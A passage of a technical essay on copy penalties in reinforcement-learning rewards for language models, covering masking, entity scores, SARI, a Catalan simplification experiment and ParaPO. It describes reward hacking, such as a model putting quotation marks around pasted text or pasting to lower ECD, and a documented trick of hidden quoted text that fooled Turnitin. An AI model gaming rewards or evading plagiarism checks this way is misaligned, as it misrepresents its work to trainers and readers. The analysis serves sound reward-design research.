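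Code has clearer boundaries because a fence encloses all of it. But when the answer is a corrected program, masking the fenced text leaves only a sentence or two of explanation to score. For both kinds of text, turning the penalty off is simpler than masking almost everything and scoring the rest.

### Hiding copied text inside the exemption

If quotations are exempt, a model can avoid the copy penalty by putting quotation marks around three pasted paragraphs. Neither the support checker nor a search for altered quotations would catch this, because the text matches the source exactly.

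GRPO could reinforce this quickly. If one of eight otherwise tied answers happens to put its copied text in quotation marks, only that answer avoids the deduction, and it gets the same +2.65 advantage as an undetected false name in the earlier example.

The documented cases involve students, whose essays are checked for plagiarism instead of being scored by a reward, but the exemption for quoted text is the same. For the 2021 article *Some students plagiarism tricks, and tips for effective check*, Elkhatat, Elsaid and Almeer copied 7,500 words from Wikipedia and put quotation marks around every paragraph, in white type too small for a reader to see. They submitted the file to nine plagiarism checkers. All nine had detected at least 91% of the text without the marks, but Turnitin, iThenticate and PlagScan each detected less than 40% with them. The other six still worked.

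The failure depends on a Turnitin setting. In *Can Students Trick Turnitin?*, an article on the company's own site, Campbell writes that some students put quotation marks around a whole essay. She says this doesn't work because Turnitin counts quoted text unless the instructor chooses to exclude it. The instructor also sees a warning if a large share of the essay is in quotation marks. Elkhatat and colleagues saw this warning in their test, where Turnitin reported that more than 30% of the file was quoted. An instructor who sees the warning can open the file, but no one is there to respond to a warning when a reward function scores text during training.

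Citations can also hide copied text. If an instructor excludes cited text, Turnitin's report leaves out the whole sentence attached to a citation, even if that sentence was pasted without quotation marks. Training under the same rule would encourage a model to add a citation to everything it pasted.

Code fences are slightly harder to abuse, because software can test whether their contents are code. A parser would reject a news paragraph in a block labelled as Python, but it would accept the same paragraph written as a comment.

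### Limiting what the mask exempts

The simplest remedy is to cap exempt text. If at most 20% of an answer can be exempt, Strathern's 13-word sentence is fully exempt in any answer of 65 words or more, but three pasted paragraphs are not. A 50-word contract clause would be fully exempt only in an answer of at least 250 words, so legal work needs a higher cap.

*Scoring Without the Engine* (2026) scores web pages partly on how much quotable text they contain, and its method shows a drawback of a fixed cap. It gives full marks when quotable sentences make up 10% of the page, but it counts at most ten of them, to stop people stuffing pages with quotable text. A page of 200 sentences can therefore reach only 5%, which earns half marks, even if twenty of its sentences are quotable. The paper describes this as a deliberate trade-off.

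A gradual limit does less damage near the boundary than a hard cutoff. *RecaLLM* (2026) rewards a model for copying relevant passages into marked spans, and the reward stops growing once a span overlaps enough with the right passage. The first few spans carry no penalty. Beyond an allowance that depends on the text's length, the reward halves each time the density of spans rises by a set amount. Malformed spans incur a separate deduction. A copy penalty could treat quotations the same way, exempting one or two and penalizing the rest progressively more.

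Another remedy is to exempt only spans marked in the source before the model writes anything. Quotation marks that the model adds then have no effect. Fang and colleagues train on documents in which an automated process has labelled the relevant evidence, and their penalty is

$$R_{\text{dist}} = \beta \cdot \text{Overlap}_n(y \,\|\, x^{\text{dist}})$$

where $x^{\text{dist}}$ is the irrelevant part of the prompt and $\beta$ sets the weight. Copying the evidence costs nothing under this term, whatever punctuation surrounds it. The labels mark relevance, though, and a relevant paragraph usually contains plenty of wording that the model could change.

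For quotations, the source's own quotation marks could serve as the labels. A model could then quote what a minister said but not the reporter's narration around it. This rule would miss "without undue delay" in the worked example, because only the rewrite puts it in quotation marks. It would also exempt nearly all of a published interview.

*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) ignores the markup and uses a judge model to assess why words were copied. The model being trained imitates a human user in conversation. Software first scans its reply for five-word matches with the user's earlier messages and the current context. If it finds none, the copy penalty is zero. If it finds a match, the judge decides whether the reply repeats the words naturally, in order to answer or disagree with them. The reply isn't penalized for lacking quotation marks. Text copied from the user's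 history without such a reason gets a high penalty.

A judge model comes closest to separating natural quotation from pasted text, which string matching can't do, and adding quotation marks to pasted text should do little to avoid the penalty. This method requires an extra model call for each flagged reply, and the judge can be wrong. A judge that excuses natural quotation may also be easier to fool in a long report than in a short chat message, since a report has more legitimate reasons to quote.

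### Tests with and without a mask

No published experiment seems to have trained the same model under a copy penalty both with and without a mask. Such a test may exist under another name, since researchers also call masking delexicalisation, anonymisation or protection. The copy penalty that Pham and colleagues tested does not exempt names or quotations.

In the style-transfer study, Upadhyay and colleagues trained one version of their model without the mask on the content reward, and human raters preferred the version with it. But the version without the mask also distributed reward among the tokens differently, so the preference can't be attributed to the mask. The before-and-after figures for news boilerplate are less confounded, but they come from a detector that no model was trained to evade.

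## Penalties adjusted by entities, reference texts or instructions

Masking a protected name removes the penalty for copying it but adds no penalty for leaving it out. Rewarding a model for keeping the name requires information about what the output should contain. This can come from the names in the source, a text that a person has already written for the same prompt, or the user's instructions.

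A reward for new wording can favour errors if it makes no allowance for names or numbers. *Unsupervised Paraphrasing via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Oymak and Hristidis, 2020) rewards a paraphraser for fluency, similar meaning and different wording. The wording reward is one minus the BLEU score between the paraphrase and its input, averaged over single words and word pairs, with no exception for names or numbers. A simplified version that counts only new words and pairs gives 0.18 to the accurate short summary of the data-protection source and 0.35 to the false summary, which contains "Supervisor" and "1,428".

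As a safeguard, the reward gives no credit for similarity if the two sentences are too far apart in meaning, or so close that the model has probably copied its input. But the similarity score compares whole sentences, so one wrong name may not change it much. In the paper's example, the name is kept when the draft "how can i serve in microsoft" becomes "how do i get a job at microsoft".

### Scoring missing and added names

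Rawte, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *RADIANT*, propose a score that counts names directly. They call it Entity-Context Divergence (ECD), and lower is better:

$$\text{ECD} = \frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_{e \in \text{common}}\left(1 - \frac{|W_s(e) \cap W_o(e)|}{|W_s(e) \cup W_o(e)|}\right) + \sigma\sum_{e \in \text{missing}}\text{rank}(e) + \sigma\sum_{e \in \text{added}}\text{rank}(e)\right]$$

$n$ is the number of entities that the source and the output share, $W_s(e)$ and $W_o(e)$ are the sets of words near entity $e$ in the source and in the output, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the divergence scores. The first sum compares the words around each shared entity. The other two penalise entities that the output omits and entities that it introduces.

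A model that writes "Supervisor" instead of "Board" is penalized twice, once for the missing name and once for the new one. Under a plain copy penalty, the same error lowered the deduction.

The paper defines rank(e) only as the entity's rank in the text. If rank 1 means the most prominent entity, the formula penalizes leaving out a minor name more than leaving out the main one. The score is also undefined when an output shares no names with its source, because $n$ is then zero.

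The first sum is the bigger difficulty because it falls as the output copies more of the wording around each entity. The table shows this sum for the data-protection source, using three words on either side of each entity. The entities are Article 17, the Board, the date and the figure.

| Output | Average divergence | Missing | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source, pasted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A bare list of the four entities | 0.74 | 0 | 0 |
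| Accurate short summary | 0.76 | 1 | 0 |
| False short summary | 0.71 | 3 | 2 |
| Faithful rewrite | 0.86 | 1 | 0 |

The pasted source gets a perfect score, and the bare list scores higher than both accurate texts. ECD detects the false summary only through the two name penalties. The false summary scores slightly higher than the accurate one on the surrounding words alone.

RADIANT's purpose is to make models use retrieved text, so it has no reason to discourage copying. Rawte and colleagues gave models the titles of New York Times articles from 2023 and 2024, along with the most relevant 30% of the sentences from 15 web pages, and asked for an article. They found that most of the six models they tested integrated the retrieved material poorly. They then used ECD to pick the better of two answers and trained on the pairs with a modified form of DPO, which maximises

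$$\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi(y^- \mid x)} + \gamma\big(\text{ECD}(y^-) - \text{ECD}(y^+)\big)$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $y^-$ the rejected one. If the pairs are fixed before training, as they usually are in DPO, the second term is a constant and doesn't affect the update. ECD then matters only for deciding which answer to prefer.

The evidence that this works is thin. The paper shows the before-and-after comparison for only one model, Gemma-7b-it, because of limited computing power, and only as a graph. It also reports that ECD fell during training for two Llama models and Gemma-2-9B. But the training was meant to reduce ECD, and a model can do that by pasting. The main results don't show how much of the gain came from pasting.

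For a copy penalty, it makes more sense to keep the two name terms and drop the one that rewards shared wording. With $S(y)$ as the share of supported sentences and $c_{\text{mask}}$ as the masked copy share from the previous section, the reward could be

$$R = S(y) - \lambda\,c_{\text{mask}}(y) - \mu\,\frac{\text{required names missing}}{\text{required names}} - \nu\,\frac{\text{names added}}{\text{names in the output}}$$

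If all four entities are required and $\mu$ and $\nu$ are both 0.1, the accurate short summary loses 0.025 for omitting Article 17, and the false one loses 0.142. Under the plain copy penalty with Qwen3.5-9B's weight, the false summary scored 0.030 higher than the accurate one. No published study appears to have trained a model on this combination, and someone still has to decide which names are required, because a summary of 15 web pages can't include them all.

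### Lists of names and short forms

Rewarding a model for the share of the source's entities that it repeats encourages it to write lists. "Article 17, European Data Protection Board, 12 May 2025, 1,482" contains all four entities, while the faithful rewrite contains three. The list adds no false entities, so a penalty for additions doesn't lower its score. A mask that exempts entities from the copy penalty makes the problem worse because it protects every word of the list.

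*Iterative Edit-Based Unsupervised Sentence Simplification* (2020) describes a program that simplifies a sentence by trying edits and keeping those that improve a score. Giving more weight to the entity part of the score made the sentences longer and more complex, because deleting an entity then lowered the score more.

A reward for fluency should discourage a model from writing a bare list of names. In *Keep it Simple*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) trained a model to simplify paragraphs with a reward that multiplies scores for fluency, simplicity and salience. To measure salience, a second model reads the simplified text and tries to fill in words removed from the original. A model trained without the fluency score wrote fragments such as "NASA's Curiosity rover. celebrated." One trained without the salience score wrote mostly complete sentences but dropped "Mars" and "3,000 days".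 The model trained with all three scores kept both details. These are single printed examples, but they show why a score for names should be combined with one for fluency.

*Keep it Simple* also sets the whole reward to zero if the output contains any entity that the original paragraph lacks. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that this punishes some valid changes, such as replacing La Paz with Bolivia. They keep the rule because most of the new entities their models introduced were wrong.

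Short forms have the same problem. If the entity recogniser labels "the Board" as an organisation, the string doesn't match "European Data Protection Board", so a sentence that any reader would understand gets no credit. "EDPB" fails too. A model trained under this rule would learn to repeat the full name every time, or to write "it" even where that is unclear.

More flexible matching helps with some of these cases. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, present a score for evaluating summaries that expands acronyms, so that "WHO" matches "World Health Organization". *Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge* (2025) describes a summariser trained with an earlier score from the same line of work, the Entity Hallucination Index, as a reward. Acronym expansion doesn't cover "the Board", though. A developer could accept the last word of any name that the output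 has already given in full, but this would also accept "the Board" when it refers to a different board.

CHI is also lenient with numbers. It treats 2,500 and 2.5K as equal, accepts totals that follow from figures in the source, and allows a difference of up to 5% for rounding. But 1,428 differs from 1,482 by only 3.6%, so the swapped digits in the false summary would pass. A training reward would need to limit this tolerance to numbers that the output marks as rounded, with a word like "about".

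### Rewarding each word that should stay

The style-transfer reward that Upadhyay and colleagues designed does more than mask the style words. It also pays the model for each content word that it keeps:

$$r_t = (1 - \text{mask}_t)\cdot\frac{1}{|G_t|}\sum_{g \in G_t} v(g)$$

$G_t$ contains the sequences of one, two or three words that begin or end at word $t$. For each sequence $g$, $v(g)$ is +1 if $g$ occurs within two words of the same position in the input, and −1 otherwise. The mask is 1 for words that carry the style, which the researchers identify from the attention scores of a style classifier.

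When "the pizza was rather bland" becomes "the pizza was quite delicious", the copied word "was" gets a reward of +0.2, because three of its five sequences match and the two that include "quite" don't. A separate reward for style encourages the change to "delicious", and a third encourages fluency. Human raters judged the complete system 21% better overall than earlier ones, averaged over two datasets.

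In a copy penalty, names and figures would take the place of the content words. An exact match would increase the reward for names and figures and reduce it for other words.

The position rule would have to be dropped. Words mostly stay in place in style transfer, but the data-protection rewrite moves the date from near the end of the sentence to the front. The rule would give all three words of the date −1, as if the model had made them up.

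### How SARI uses a reference text

Entity scores miss required words that aren't names, such as "shall" and "written" in a lease. A person who has already rewritten the clause for the same purpose will have kept the words that matter, or most of them. SARI, the simplification score in the Catalan reward, takes such a rewrite as its reference and averages three parts:

$$\text{SARI} = \frac{\text{Keep} + \text{Add} + \text{Delete}}{3}$$

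The Keep part measures whether the source words that remain in the output are also in the reference. Add measures whether the output's new words are in the reference, and Delete measures whether the words it removed are also absent from the reference. Each part balances precision (the share of the output's choices that were right) against recall (the share of the reference's choices that the output matched). The full score uses sequences of one to four words.

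Suppose the source is "the tenant shall give written notice" and the reference changes "shall" to "must". The table shows the scores for single words out of 100.

| Output | Keep | Add | Delete | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the tenant must give written notice | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| the tenant must give notice | 89 | 100 | 67 | 85 |
| the tenant may give written notice | 100 | 0 | 100 | 67 |
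| the tenant shall give written notice | 91 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

Copying "written notice" earns credit because the reference also kept it, and dropping "written" lowers the score by 15 points. No one had to mark the word as protected. But the version with "may", which turns a duty into an option, scores more than twice as high as the exact copy, because SARI gives it full marks for removing "shall", however bad the replacement is. Using longer sequences changes the scores but not the ranking.

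SARI already works as a copy penalty, because an unchanged copy adds and deletes nothing. *GRS* (2022) reports that on Newsela, a set of news articles that editors rewrote for children, copying every sentence unchanged scores 36.72 for Keep and zero for Add and Delete, or 12.24 overall. The unsupervised simplification systems in the same comparison scored between 36 and 39.

SARI also has loopholes. *Revisiting non-English Text Simplification* (2023) notes that cutting the last 20% of a sentence's words earns a high SARI score because the result balances keeping and deleting. Doing this to the data-protection source would remove "May 2025, citing 1,482 complaints" and leave a sentence that ends "on 12".

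### The Catalan experiment

*Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* deducts a further 0.5 when the output copies the whole input. If the reference both adds and removes words, such a copy can score at most 33 on SARI, which gives a reward of 0.33. The deduction reduces that reward to zero, as would any deduction above 0.33.

The experiment barely tested the exemption for references identical to the source. The training data came from ASSET, which contains 2,000 English sentences with ten simplifications each, written by crowd workers. Before training, the researchers removed pairs in which the simplification nearly copied the source, so copying can have been the right answer for few, if any, of the remaining sentences.

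They used GRPO to train three versions of IberianLLM-7B-Instruct, one on the English data and the others on its machine translations into Catalan and Spanish. They tested all three on Catalan sentences from ASSET and on 304 from iDEM, a collection of expert simplifications.

| SARI on Catalan text | ASSET | iDEM |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.75 | 43.31 |
| Trained on Catalan | 50.42 | 42.82 |
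| Trained on Spanish | 49.77 | 42.47 |
| Trained on English | 50.41 | 44.50 |

All three models improved on ASSET, but only the one trained on English improved significantly on iDEM. The iDEM result deserves more weight, because the same ASSET sentence could appear in both the training and test data with different references. Each row of results comes from a single training run, and the metric used to evaluate the models also makes up most of the training reward. The paper gives no comparison without the copying deduction, so the deduction's effect is unknown.

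Before training, the model often failed to stop and wrote until it reached the maximum length. These overlong outputs often scored higher on SARI than the same outputs cut short, because the extra text gave them more chances to match the reference. The researchers therefore added a length penalty, which multiplies the reward by $\exp(-4\,\Delta L / L_{\text{ref}})$ when an output is more than five words longer than its reference, where $\Delta L$ is the excess and $L_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference's length. A 30-word output with a 20-word reference keeps 14% of its reward. During training, the share of outputs that incurred this penalty fell from almost 50% to between 0 and 5%.

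### Too few references

Every training prompt needs at least one reference, and one is often not enough. If the writer of the only reference shortens the Board's name to "the Board", the full name looks like unnecessary copying, though another writer might have kept it. Zhang and Lapata (2017) used SARI as a reward much earlier, in *Sentence Simplification with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and warn that with a single noisy reference it also rewards accidental wording. The largest multi-reference set they describe has eight references for each of about 2,350 sentences and was meant mainly for tuning and testing. ASSET has ten per sentence, but the Catalan reward compared each output with only one of them at a time.

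Zhang and Lapata tried to reduce the noise by also calculating SARI with the output and the reference swapped, which estimates how plausible the reference is. They gave the swapped score 90% of the weight. This may help with bad references, but it doesn't add missing ones.

The Catalan researchers used translated references because Catalan has so few simplified texts, but these brought no gain on iDEM. They would have preferred a score that needs no reference, which exists for English but not for Catalan. However, a reward without references also lacks evidence of which words a careful writer kept.

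### Training a model to follow copying instructions

Sometimes only the user knows whether exact wording matters. A tenant may want a lease explained, while the tenant's lawyer wants the clause itself. *ParaPO*, by Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), trains a model to respond to this difference. It addresses regurgitation, a fault in which a model may reproduce text memorised during its original training without being asked. The experiments don't involve copying from a document in the prompt.

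The researchers gave each model the first 64 tokens of passages from a million web documents and compared the next 32 tokens it generated with the real ones. They kept the 16,000 passages that it reproduced best and had a larger model paraphrase them. They then used DPO to train the smaller model to prefer each paraphrase to the original.

In another version, every training pair came with the instruction "Copying: Yes" or "Copying: No". The paraphrase was the better answer with "No", but the researchers reversed the pair with "Yes" so that the model learned to prefer the exact text. They also mixed in ordinary preference data to preserve the model's other abilities.

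The tests of Tulu3-8B measured regurgitation, the percentage of web passages that the model continued almost word for word, and quotation recall, the percentage of well-known books and poems whose opening it could produce on request.

| Tulu3-8B | Regurgitation | Quotation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Before ParaPO | 19.9 | 28.0 |
| Told not to copy, no further training | 16.0 | 17.3 |
| ParaPO | 15.7 | 5.5 |
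| ParaPO with ordinary preference data | 16.7 | 16.5 |
| With instructions and ordinary data, copying allowed | 16.1 | 27.5 |
| With instructions and ordinary data, copying not allowed | 7.6 | 10.5 |

Without instructions, ParaPO reduced regurgitation by about a fifth and recall of requested quotations by four-fifths, because the training discouraged exact wording in general. A copy penalty could do the same damage to the copying of text from a prompt. Adding ordinary preference data restored part of the lost recall. With the instructions as well, the model kept nearly all of its recall when copying was allowed and cut regurgitation by more than half when it wasn't.

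Telling the original model not to copy reduced regurgitation by a fifth, but it also reduced quotation recall by more than a third. The model needed training on both instructions before it could tell them apart reliably. Forbidding copying also lowered its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, from 32.8 to 23.9.

Quotation recall is a loose measure of exactness. An opening counts as recalled if more than half of its first 50 words match in order, so a quotation with twenty wrong words could pass. The altered version of Strathern's sentence, with 11 of 13 words intact, would pass by that standard. The result shows that the model still produced the right passage, but not that it got every word right.

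In creative writing, ParaPO reduced eleven-word matches with a large collection of web text but left five-word matches almost unchanged. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model learned to depart from a memorised text only after reproducing a long stretch of it. If a model did this when quoting a contract clause, it would get the opening right and make an error near the end.

The method should extend fairly easily to documents in the prompt. A trainer could apply the copy penalty when the instructions require the model's own words and reward exact matches when they require a quotation. The task may be easier, because the model can read the text instead of recalling it. But Chen and colleagues tested only two fixed instructions and models of up to 8 billion parameters, and left more varied instructions to future work. Many real requests also require both quotations and the model's own words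 in one answer.

### What each method must know in advance

| Basis for the score | Needed before scoring | Required text it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Entities | The names and figures in each source, and which of them the answer needs | Legal verbs, negations, quotations without names |
| Reference texts | At least one human-written answer for each training prompt | Anything the reference's writer left out or reworded |
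| Instructions | Whether the user wants exact wording | Names and figures in an answer that should otherwise be in the model's own words |

Entity scores are the easiest to extend to new documents because software can find most names, with the errors described in the previous section. But the software can't determine whether an answer needs a given name. A reference text shows which names the answer to one prompt needs, but it is available only during training, so the model has to generalise from the examples. An instruction takes the trainer little work, but the user has to remember to give it. Authored-Sentence Credit, the reward from Pham and colleagues, needs none of this information, but it gives a mostly quoted sentence no credit even when the user asked for one.

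Suppose a tenant asks a model to explain the notice clause in a lease and quote it exactly. An entity score doesn't protect the clause from the copy penalty, because "the tenant shall give written notice" contains no name or figure. A reference text protects the clause if its writer quoted it. An instruction that allows copying also protects it, but if the instruction removes the penalty for the whole answer, the model can copy its explanation from the rest of the lease too. The reward would have to remove the penalty only for the clause, which requires marking the clause in the lease before the model writes its answer.
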